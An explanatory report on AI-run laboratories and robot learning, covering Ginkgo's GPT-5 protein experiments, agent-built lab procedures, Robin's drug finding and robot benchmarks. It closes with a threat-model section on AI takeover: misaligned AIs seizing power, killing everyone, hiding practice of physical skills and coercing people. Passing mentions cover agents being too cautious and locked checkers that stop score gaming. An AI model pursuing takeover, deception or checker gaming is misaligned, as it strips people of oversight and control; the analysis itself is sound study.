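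The number of recipes differs between accounts. OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. The preprint's results section gives 29,527 on 480 plates, but its discussion repeats the larger figures. The counts for individual rounds add up to 28,008. Follow-up tests might account for some of the difference, but the smaller total is safer to use because it comes with a breakdown.

#### Where the $422 came from

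The best recipe produced protein at $422 per gram, compared with $698 for Olsen and colleagues' recipe. Each figure is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre and cost about $1,283 per litre, while the old one yielded 2.39 grams and cost about $1,668.

Ginkgo's staff obtained those yields by hand in small tubes. Tubes let in more oxygen than the robots' plates, which usually increases the yield. In the 384-well plates, the winning recipe produced 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth as much. Olsen and colleagues had also used tubes, so the comparison is reasonable in that respect. But the robots were optimising performance in plates, and another recipe that produced 0.78 grams per litre in plates ranked fifth of six in tubes.

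Lysate and DNA account for over 90% of the old recipe's cost, and the new recipe used less of both. The drop from $698 to $422 breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change, made in this order | Cost per gram afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues' recipe | $698 | |
| Use less lysate and DNA | $564 | $134 |
| Use cheaper amounts of the other ingredients | $537 | $27 |
| Raise the yield from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre | $422 | $115 |

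The preprint gives the same amounts of lysate and DNA for all reactions unless otherwise noted, which suggests that people, not GPT-5, set them. About half of the saving may therefore have come from that choice. But using less lysate and DNA would normally reduce the yield, and GPT-5 found mixtures that still produced plenty of protein.

The figures for the old recipe come from Olsen and colleagues' paper, so Ginkgo's better lysate might have raised that recipe's yield too. A fairer test would run both recipes side by side with the same lysate and DNA.

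It's also unclear how widely useful the recipes will be. Smith and colleagues tried one on twelve other proteins. Six were plentiful enough to detect with a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

#### The people behind the machines

Smith and colleagues describe the human work as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their list of contributors shows what that included.

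| Work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Making the DNA | 7 |
| Preparing the lysate | 8 |
| Preparing stock solutions | 5 |
| Purifying protein to calibrate the measurements | 2 |
| Loading and unloading machines, and running manual experiments | 8 |
| Monitoring the laboratory remotely | 6 |

Some people did more than one job. Altogether, 27 did physical work and another six watched the laboratory remotely. To make the lysate, staff grew bacteria in five-litre vessels, washed and froze them, broke them open in a high-pressure machine and removed the debris. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk.

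The list does not include the hours worked, and much of this work supplied many experiments at once. Each well needed five millionths of a litre of lysate, so all 480 plates needed less than a litre, not counting waste. An automated laboratory can greatly reduce the human work per experiment but rely on skilled people for every batch of materials.

### How much a day of experiments can show

The laboratory tested 29,527 recipes in six months, or about 160 a day. How much it learned also depended on how much the measurements varied, because four wells with the same recipe never give exactly the same result.

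Let c be the standard deviation of repeated wells, as a percentage of their average. The average of n wells then has an uncertainty of c/√n. Comparing two recipes combines two of these uncertainties, giving c × √(2/n). For a difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it must be about 1.96 times as large as this:

d = 1.96 × c × √(2/n).

With four wells per recipe, √(2/4) is about 0.71, so d is about 1.39 × c.

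| Variation between wells | Smallest difference that counts as significant | True difference needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 24% | 34% |
| 40% | 55% | 79% |

The last column is larger because chance can also hide a real difference. A recipe that is truly 24% better would pass the test only about half the time. The calculation assumes that errors in different wells are independent and roughly bell-shaped, that results vary equally for both recipes, and that the researchers already know how large the variation is. Comparing recipes on different plates is harder because each plate can have its own errors.

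In the first round at Ginkgo's laboratory, GPT-5 flagged in its notes that repeats on some plates varied by more than 40%. Staff investigated by hand. They diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to keep solids from forming. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

The number of wells needed to detect a given difference is proportional to c², so cutting the variation from 40% to 17% had the same effect as running (40/17)², or about 5.5, times as many wells. Without fixing the solutions, Ginkgo would have needed more than five times as many machines or more than five times as long. In this case, a few experienced people with pipettes probably improved the system's ability to learn more than a large expansion of the robots would have.

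A good software test gives the same answer every time, so one run is normally enough to show whether a change fixed a bug. In the laboratory, detecting a 5% improvement would take 89 wells per recipe, even at the lower level of variation. Software tests are also faster. At one test a second, a computer would finish 160 tests in under three minutes, and about 118,000 tests, the number of wells for all 29,527 recipes, in 33 hours.

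Testing so many recipes also means that some will look better by chance. If 29,527 recipes were all exactly as good as the one they were compared with, about 740 would still look significantly better. Smith and colleagues sensibly retested the leading recipes to address this.

A model can also learn from patterns across thousands of wells, which reveal much smaller effects than a single comparison can. In round 6, for example, recipes containing the ingredient spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes contained spermidine, and those recipes may also have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. They could test whether spermidine raises yield by making the same recipes with and without it.

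The preprint describes the data as large enough for reinforcement learning, which is plausible for training a model on this one process. Mehta and colleagues improved a model's customer-support skills with only 1,000 tasks, although a computer could rerun those tasks at any time. For broad laboratory skill, a model would probably learn much less from 36,000 variations on one mixture than from fewer, very different experiments.

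### Adding a procedure

Ginkgo's robots repeated one kind of experiment for six months. A research laboratory also has to run new kinds of experiments, for which engineers usually have to connect new equipment and program each step. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do much of this work.

The agents, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, started with a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to the equipment's controls. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, and worked out which operations were missing. They then developed those operations in the simulation and, with a user's approval, refined them on the real equipment. Deliberating over every movement was too slow for the chemistry, so once a procedure worked, the agents saved it as an ordinary program that used the language model only if something unexpected happened.

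For the main demonstration, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, from ingredients that chemists had used before. An agent wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, which filled a 96-well plate with mixtures of different acidity and composition. A robot arm took the plate to a sealing machine, put it down to grip it from another side, and loaded it into an instrument. The instrument kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured the mixtures' glow. In the best well, the glow strengthened throughout the eight hours, as expected if the crystals were growing.

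| Project | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Wrote the pipetting program, then planned and carried out the plate transfers | Supplied initial information, approved the plan, mixed the stock solutions and filled the plate that the robot drew from |
| Chemistry in a flow of liquid | Modelled the tubing, developed pumping procedures and ran ten reactions | Built the original equipment, supervised, and helped find the right depth for a needle |
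| A missing vial holder | Designed the holder, printed it in plastic and installed it with a robot arm | Designed the stirring device that the holder fits into |
| Preparing six vials across two workstations | Planned and performed the work in simulation only | No physical work |
| Carrying samples between floors of a building | Planned and performed the work in simulation only | Supplied a plan of the building |

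The flow chemistry project tested the agents' model on data that had not been used to build it. In twelve new journeys through the tubing, each lasting five to ten minutes, the liquid arrived within 1.4 seconds of the predicted time. A model this accurate lets an agent try out pumping plans before using any chemicals.

Together these results show that agents can add a real procedure to a laboratory under supervision, but they don't yet show that this saves work. Bai and colleagues say the next step is to measure whether repeated use improves performance and reduces the engineering effort and human help needed for new tasks. During development, the agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, were too cautious to make progress, or disagreed with one another until a person stepped in.

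Repeated trials give a better idea of reliability. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed laboratory robot that reuses old skills and asks a person to teach it a new one when it can't find a way to perform it. People also review its list of what a procedure requires. For its second task, the robot reused 17 types of skill unchanged, revised two and acquired five. It completed all of a 20-step task in 66% of 50 runs, and all of a 31-step task in 58%.

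If every step were equally reliable, each would have to succeed 98.3% of the time for all 31 to be completed 58% of the time (0.983³¹ ≈ 0.58). At 99.9% per step, the whole task would succeed about 97% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues tested 25 individual skills 50 times each, 17 never failed and the least reliable succeeded 84% of the time, so a few difficult steps may cause most of the incomplete runs.

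An AI system can also write valid instructions for experiments that its robot isn't equipped to carry out. R&D World reports that, for four of five test experiments, a system called AutoLabs always produced instructions that its robot could load. The robot could fully carry out only two of the five.

### Repairs at night

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes A-Lab running past midnight with nobody in the room. If a rack sticks, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, even a familiar procedure stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

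Remote repair affects the number of people a laboratory needs more than the skills they need. One student can watch several machines overnight, but must still recognise a fault and know whether it's safe to continue. A spill the robots can't clean up has to wait until someone arrives. A-Lab's builders have also had to adapt equipment meant for people. Early on, they attached a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

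An AI agent could take over some of this troubleshooting, but only if it can tell when something has gone wrong. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether they had worked. Their robot could do delicate insertions only after they gave the agent readings of force and twist, because the cameras didn't show enough. Better sensors may therefore reduce human work as much as a more capable model would.

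Repairs also complicate claims about speed. Sisson reports that A-Lab now works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a fault stops the work from midnight until eight in the morning, the laboratory loses a third of that day's running time. Laboratories could make such comparisons more useful by publishing how often they stop and how many hours people spend preparing, supervising and repairing them.

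### From a promising result to an explanation

In some projects, AI has done more of the reasoning and none of the lab work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin, a group of AI agents, to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed treating the disease by helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. It then suggested 30 existing drugs that might do this, and researchers tested five of the highest-ranked candidates on cells.

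One drug, Y-27632, worked. Robin recommended measuring which genes it affected and proposed more drugs for a second round. Researchers tested ten of them, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for another eye disease. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven, with people carrying out the physical experiments.

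People also made some of the intellectual decisions. Robin proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Robin's outlines were too imprecise to follow as protocols, so someone had to work out the details at the bench. Its data-analysis agent also relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

Two analyses of the same data gave very different estimates of how well ripasudil worked. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells and signals to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that such choices can affect the conclusion. Here the choice of analysis changed the estimate more than fourfold, far more than the 17% variation between Ginkgo's wells. Running more experiments would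 not have resolved the difference.

Robin's proposed explanation needs more testing too. In cells treated with Y-27632, a gene called ABCA1, which helps cells get rid of fats, was about three times as active. The increase might be part of how the drug helps, or it might happen whenever cells take in more debris. Ghareeb and colleagues say further experiments are needed to show whether the gene changes are specific to this treatment. Researchers could also disable ABCA1 and see whether the drug still works.

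The version published in Nature in May 2026 included tests on human retinal cells and a second possible mechanism, involving the cells' daily rhythm. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Robin found a promising use for an existing drug and suggested sensible ways to investigate it, which is more than improving a known recipe. To establish why the drug works and whether it helps patients, people will have to run experiments that could prove Robin's explanation wrong.

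## How well can AI control robots in laboratories and factories?

A robot that could handle an unfamiliar tube or a stuck cap would take over much of the work people still do in automated laboratories. Developers now train such robots instead of programming every movement, and language models can help.

### Teaching a robot to move

Developers usually start with the kind of demonstration Brooks describes, in which a person steers the robot through a task. Software records the camera images and the commands, and a neural network learns to give the same command when it receives a similar image. Many of these networks are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics 2 models with a mix of human steering, videos and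 simulations, and that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

When a robot learns by imitation, small errors tend to grow. If it drifts a centimetre to the left of where people held the gripper, the recordings don't show what to do from there, so its next movement is likely to be worse. A person can watch the robot work, take over when it goes wrong, and add those corrections to the recordings. The developer can also use RL, in which the robot practises to improve a score.

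Many systems combine the two. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics*, train a VLA model to make this quantity as small as possible, on average:

L = 0.5 × |a* − a|² − Q(s, a)

Here a is the movement the model chooses in situation s, a* is the recorded movement, and Q(s, a) is the predicted future reward from choosing a. The first term keeps the robot's movements close to the recorded ones, and the second lets them differ where the predicted reward is higher.

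Both methods need robot data, which is much scarcer than text. People have filled the internet with writing, but hardly anyone has recorded joint angles and motor commands. Each recording also suits a particular robot body, since a longer arm needs different commands to reach the same tube. This mismatch between robots may be getting easier to overcome. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

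Practice on physical robots is also slow. XDOF, the robotics company that tested GPT-6.2 Astra on two-armed robots, can run only 480 attempts a day on six workstations, according to 量子位.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

A large language model might take three seconds to choose a movement, and in that time a robot arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 60 centimetres. Developers therefore tend to divide the work as Binder expects, with a small, fast model moving the arm.

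The robots in *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) have two fast layers. A trained policy, the program that chooses movements, sets new targets 30 times a second. A simpler controller adjusts the motors 100 times a second. At the same arm speed, the arm moves about seven millimetres between the policy's decisions and two between the controller's. For each joint, the controller applies

torque = k_p × (target − position) − k_d × speed + gravity correction.

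A proportional-derivative (PD) controller pushes a robot's joint harder the farther the joint is from its target, and brakes harder the faster the joint moves. The constants k_p and k_d set the strength of the push and the braking, respectively.

The gripper closes with a limited force, so a badly aimed push stalls instead of breaking something. The robots can also detect slipping from the torque on the gripper's motor, a crude substitute for the sense of touch that Brooks thinks dexterity requires.

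A larger model can then track the whole task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes one that recognises when a step, such as pouring coffee, is finished. It does this with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for deciding when to fetch the next box of parts. But if liquid flows at five grams a second, stopping a second late pours five grams too much, so a laboratory robot needs a faster controller to end the pour.

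### Rewarding each stage of a laboratory task

Transferring liquid with a pipette takes hundreds of small movements. If the robot gets a reward only at the end, it may never receive one, and like a model that fails all eight attempts at a mathematics problem, it has no success to learn from. Partial credit would help, but someone would normally have to write a scoring rule for every procedure. Qiu and colleagues extract the stages from demonstrations instead:

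1. Software converts each camera image in a demonstration into a list of numbers and finds the moments when the list changes most abruptly. These are often the important ones, such as the pipette tip entering the liquid.
2. It keeps six of those moments and adds two others to make eight stages.
3. When the robot faces a new scene, a second model predicts what each stage should look like there.
4. As the robot practises, software compares the views from its wrist camera and a side camera with the next predicted stage. When they are similar enough, the robot earns a reward and the software moves on to the following stage.

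Each stage is worth 1.3 times as much as the one before, and the eight stages add up to 10 points, so the first is worth 0.42 and the last 2.63. The robot loses 0.05 points for every tenth of a second it takes. If one ten-second attempt completes four stages and another completes none, the first scores about −2.4 and the second −5, so training favours the first. If the robot earned points only for finishing, both would score −5.

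The researchers tried this on four real laboratory tasks. Each system practiced for 40 to 60 minutes, with a person ready to take over.

| Task | Stage rewards | Reward only at the end | Imitation with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the lid off a Petri dish | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Loading a tube into a centrifuge | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Transferring liquid | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Attaching a pipette tip | 80% | 90% | 50% |
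| Average, as reported | 82% | 47% | 42% |

A fourth system, which used another RL method, never succeeded. The second column is the most informative comparison, because that system used the same VLA model and training method and differed only in its reward. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from liquid transfer, where robots without stage rewards skipped steps, sprayed the liquid too early or hit the side of the tube. The system with stage rewards did slightly worse on pipette tips. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so if each comes from ten attempts, that difference is a single attempt.

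The test was also narrow, since the objects' starting positions varied only within a square three centimetres wide, or two centimetres for the pipette tips. The reward depends on how the scene looks, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that reflections and transparent objects can confuse it. A pipette holding half the intended volume may also look much like a full one, so a laboratory that cared about the volume would need to put a balance under the dish.

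### Coding agents that train robots

*ENPIRE* is the most direct test so far of whether an AI's skill as a computer agent helps a robot learn. Xiao and colleagues gave coding agents real two-armed robots and had them improve the robots' policies, much as an AI researcher improves a model.

People help prepare each task. They record a few minutes of successes and failures, and an agent writes a program to tell the two apart. For threading a zip tie, the program checks two camera views, because a strap can look threaded from one angle when it isn't. The agent also writes a routine that puts the objects back for another attempt, and people assess the results. After that, the agents can't change these programs, so they can't raise their scores by weakening the checker.

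The agents then work without help. The robot resets the scene, runs the current policy and checks the outcome. An agent reads the logs and videos, looks up research papers, changes the training code and tries again.

Xiao and colleagues tested a robot on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card on a computer's motherboard, and cutting a zip tie. They report success rates of up to 99%, but the robot could retry eight times within each attempt. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on about 40% of single tries would reach 99% this way. Xiao and colleagues defend counting retries because the robot's ability to see what went wrong and recover matters in real use. That is reasonable for inserting pins, but a laboratory robot can't get back a sample that it spills on its first try.

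In the block-pushing task, three agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 wrote rules for pushing the block. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movements varied.

For the later tasks, Xiao and colleagues encouraged the agents to combine methods, including imitation and RL. On the pin task, the goal was 50 successes in a row, and a team of agents approached a perfect score. The team's most helpful idea, which added 10.8 percentage points, was a term that kept the policy close to demonstrations while RL improved it. Qiu and colleagues' formula does the same. Fifty successes in a row are strong evidence of progress, though a policy that failed 5% of the time would still achieve this in about one of every 13 sets of 50 attempts.

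#### Robots waiting for software

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much faster the research went with more robots, each with its own agent. The agents shared code and could copy ideas from one another.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight | Total robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 with one, 16 with eight |
| Inserting pins | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 with one, about 5.3 with eight |

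Using eight robots made the work a little over twice as fast but took roughly three times as many robot-hours. Robots sat idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and in larger teams the agents spent more time summarising one another's work. The amount of text the agents used also grew faster than the number of robots. In this laboratory, faster agents could have sped up the research without more robots.

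After the pin experiments, the agents wrote down what they had learned, and new agents used the notes to train robots to insert graphics cards. The new agents had no access to the earlier recordings or trained policies, but they achieved a high success rate. This result alone doesn't show how much the notes helped, but it suggests that written advice can be useful to a system that can also practise, which Reed tends to underrate.

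*ENPIRE* shows that an AI model's programming skill can help a robot learn once people have set up a task that the robot can reset and check. It doesn't show that the model best at programming is also best at training robots. In a simplified block-pushing test, GPT-5.5 was fastest in Codex, OpenAI's harness, while Opus 4.7 did worse in Codex than in Anthropic's own harness, so the software around a model also mattered.

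Many laboratory tasks are harder to reset than inserting a pin. A robot can pull a pin out and try again, but it can't separate two liquids it has mixed. Each attempt uses up materials, so learning from a few attempts is more valuable.

### Keeping notes on pouring and pH

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory robot that learns from few attempts by keeping notes, while the language model that directs it stays the same. After each experiment, software records what worked, what failed and the conditions at the time, then retrieves the relevant notes before the next experiment. For example, it might record that adding about 8 grams of acid is a good first step when a solution starts at pH 7.74 and the target is pH 5.

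The robot has one arm, a gripper, a camera, a balance and a pH meter. It can choose among 11 types of action, and a program checks each choice before the arm moves. For instance, the program stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while holding a test tube.

The robot practised pouring 40 times to find good settings for a controller like the one that moves *ENPIRE*'s joints. One setting determined how early to stop, which the robot has to do because some liquid keeps flowing after the wrist turns back. It learned to stop 0.8 grams early when pouring 10 grams of water, and 2.5 grams early when pouring 20. In three 20-gram tests, its average error was 0.083 grams, compared with 0.133 for a controller tuned by hand, and it took about 11 seconds instead of 20.

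Wang and colleagues then had it pour 10 to 40 grams of water, sugar solution and olive oil, adapting the settings to each liquid and amount. It came within 0.2 grams of the target in 41 of 43 tests. The balance made this possible by giving the robot an exact score within seconds of each pour.

Adjusting pH takes more planning, because the robot has to choose what to add, measure the result and then choose again. The next table compares the same system with and without its notes when the target is pH 5. All six runs succeeded.

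| Language model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 additions, 14.5 minutes | 2 additions, 10.9 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 additions, 38.5 minutes | 2 additions, 10.2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 additions, 22.0 minutes | 3 additions, 19.1 minutes |

The notes cut the average time from 25 minutes to 13.4, but most of the reduction came from Qwen, the smallest of the three models. The safety program also blocked 15 of Qwen's proposed actions without the notes and two with them. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the difference for the other two models.

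In a harder test, the robot had to reach a target pH and electrical conductivity together, although one ingredient can change both. Notes from similar tasks reduced the number of additions from 21 to 11 and the time by 55%. The system thus improved through practice on real chemicals, without retraining. But people designed its basic skills and safety rules, and Wang and colleagues say this may limit how well it handles new operations and unfamiliar failures. The agents in *Self-Building Labs* could develop new procedures, though under human supervision.

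### The best robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows and pipetting liquid. Success rates rose from an earlier model's 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026)).

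Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed them. One Gemini model kept track of the task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they succeeded in 96% of attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The article notes that the company did not publish how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line ran.

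The 96% success rate is a more precise estimate if it comes from more attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The rate also depends on whether an attempt means one bracket or a full container, because at 96% per bracket, only about two-thirds of ten-bracket containers would have every bracket right.

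*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports a more encouraging account of training from Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive. He said the model improved a lot after a few weeks of extra training and lost little of that performance when it moved to the real line. A few weeks is short for setting up a factory process, but the training was still specific to one job.

General-purpose language models are less reliable but can attempt more varied work without a specially trained robot policy. In Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Every model reached its destination in every navigation episode. With partial credit, Astra scored 71.0, so its failed episodes earned about a quarter of the available points on average.

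A good result with one robot doesn't guarantee a good result with another. On real robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Fable 5.2 75 (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). Sol was almost level with Astra there, but with a humanoid robot it scored 17 points less and fell behind Fable.

Progress has been fast. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, there was no measurable progress for a year, but then the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival rose 21-fold. That is enough for a system that had been level with its rival to win about 21 of 22 comparisons.

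### Twenty steps in a row

A robot that is reliable at single tasks can still fail often at whole experiments. If a procedure has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, all 20 succeed in about 44% of runs (0.96²⁰).

Recovering from failures can greatly improve a robot's chance of completing a task. Suppose the robot succeeds at each step with probability p, notices a share d of its failures, and can retry each failure it notices once, with the same chance of success. If failures do no damage, each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × d × p.

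| Success on a single try | No recovery | Notices half its failures | Notices all its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8% | 44% |
| 96% | 44% | 66% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time and notices every failure completes more runs than one that succeeds 99% of the time and notices none. Improving how well robots check their work may therefore be easier than making them fail less often. Current models check badly. Dai and colleagues found that models kept building after LEGO pieces had slipped.

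The steps in a real task aren't fully independent. If every failure came from a camera being knocked out of place on one day in 25, 96% of full runs would still succeed. Some failures also can't be undone. A robot can pick up a dropped bracket, but if it adds the wrong liquid at step 18, it has to start again with fresh materials. Commenters quoted by 智东西 made a similar point about Mercedes-Benz, arguing that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

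### Is the controller or the body the limit?

Binder thinks robots mainly lack a good controller, whereas Brooks and Lee put more weight on hands, sensors and repairs. If a new model does better with the same robot, control must have been at least part of the problem. In XDOF's test, the overall success rate more than doubled in two months, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. In *ENPIRE*, robots with ordinary two-jawed grippers learned to insert pins and cut zip ties. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five rounds it painted a remarkably good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

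Other results are harder to interpret. With the same humanlike hands, Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The hands could grip and turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, which people do partly by feel. The model may have lacked skill, or the hands may have lacked a good enough sense of touch.

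The most useful missing evidence is a comparison between AI and people steering the same robots. Each task would need three success rates: people using their own hands, people steering the robot, and AI controlling the robot. Suppose these were 100%, 90% and 41%. The robot and its remote controls would account for 10 percentage points of the drop, and the AI for another 49. If people steering the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, better AI might still help, but the first thing to try would be improving the robot's hands or sensors.

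The people operating the robot by remote control would need time to practise and the same camera views as the AI. Even then, their score would only be a lower bound on what the robot can do, because remote controls are awkward and usually give little sense of touch. A well-trained AI policy might beat them. XDOF's workstations can run 480 attempts in a day, which is enough for 30 attempts at each of its 16 tasks. Even if people took five times as long as the AI, the comparison would take less than a week.

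A second experiment could test whether the robot is held back more by a lack of touch or a lack of skill. Researchers could give it fingertips that measure force, retrain the same model with and without those readings, and test both versions on bulbs, tube caps and pipette tips. If the readings raised the success rate on bulbs from 36% to 80%, Brooks would be largely right about that task. Binder would be largely right if the readings made no difference but a better model did.

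Neither experiment would show whether the hands last. That would require using them for months of ordinary work in a factory or laboratory and publishing the number of repairs.

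## Does an AI takeover require machines that can replace human labour?

Whether an AI takeover requires machines that can replace human labour depends on what takeover means. Some people find the weakness of today's robots reassuring. They argue that an AI that can't mend a power line or run a chip factory can't take over the world, because it would depend on the people it was trying to overpower. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AIs, meaning ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seizing effectively all power. On that definition, people could lose all say over the future while continuing to do their jobs.

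The argument conflates three claims: that AI needs bodies to cause great harm, that it needs them to gain lasting control, and that it needs them to survive without people. The claim about harm is the weakest, because generals do plenty of harm by giving orders that others carry out, and software already controls a lot of machinery. The claim about control has a similar weakness, since rulers rely on other people to grow food and build roads. But an AI that outlived people would need machines to maintain its computers, whereas one that ruled over people could have them do it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly concludes that an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule over people, without robots, but that to rule a world without people it would need robots that could keep going on their own.

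### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone on Planned Obsolescence that captures the claim about survival: a self-sufficient AI population. She defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to AGI, a term she thinks has become too vague to be worth arguing over.

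To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that powers and houses them. At first they could run more copies by writing more efficient software, but sooner or later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations. As materials ran short or pollution built up, they would need substitutes. Cotra expects this to require new science and technology, eventually far beyond what people have achieved. An AI that was poor at experiments might therefore keep existing machines running for some time without being self-sufficient in her sense.

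The definition depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run every power station would not meet it if people still ran them. Cotra doesn't expect the gap between what AI can do and what people let it do to last more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is keen on new technology, sells few closely regulated products, and can take over the work of suppliers that are slow to automate. A couple of years is plausible for chip design but seems optimistic for mines and power stations, which need permits and last for decades.

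### Why removing people could be self-defeating

AI Impacts makes the fullest version of the dependence argument in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that if everyone died that way in a society like today's, the AI would probably have doomed itself too. Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people run and repair with parts that other people make. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the skill involved passes between engineers through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

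These supplies would run out at very different speeds, and machines would need to learn to provide each one before the existing stock was gone. In online debates about takeover, some people estimate that the grid would fail within days or weeks without staff, which would leave very little time to learn. Some chips would keep working long past the average chip's life. If a sixth of the working chips failed each year, a stock of ten million would still include about 1.6 million after ten years and roughly 10,000 after 38. This assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the surviving chips are kept cool and powered.

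Other people in these debates imagine a much smaller beginning, in which one brilliant AI runs on a solar panel and directs two robots that collect more chips and panels and repair each other. The AI would need enough time to build a chip factory eventually, perhaps with simpler and slower machines than companies use now, but it wouldn't need one at the start. At least one sceptic accepted that such an AI could rebuild industry, slowly and painfully, if it never relied on the grid. But the scenario assumes that an AI this capable could run on one chip, and that two robots could work for years in unfamiliar places without a breakdown they couldn't repair. No robot test from 2026 comes close to showing that robots can work that long unaided.

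#### Could the AI practise first?

AI Impacts points out that an AI that expected to work out the missing skills later would be risking its future on abilities it had never tested. Even hands as good as a person's wouldn't be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't make chips. If the AI practised beforehand, people would probably notice, because running a chip factory is much harder to hide than lying about its goals. It might instead persuade or force skilled people to keep everything going while it learned, but getting the cooperation of those particular people, wherever in the world they lived, would be harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

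The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people would be alarmed to see an AI practising physical work. Companies already want AI to learn chipmaking, maintenance and construction, and would pay to train it. An observer would see an AI running a factory at its owner's request. A reader commenting on AI Impacts agrees that an AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long, and that the essay leaves out the AI's point of view. An AI with the influence of a chief financial officer at a medium-sized technology company might be able to shorten that time.

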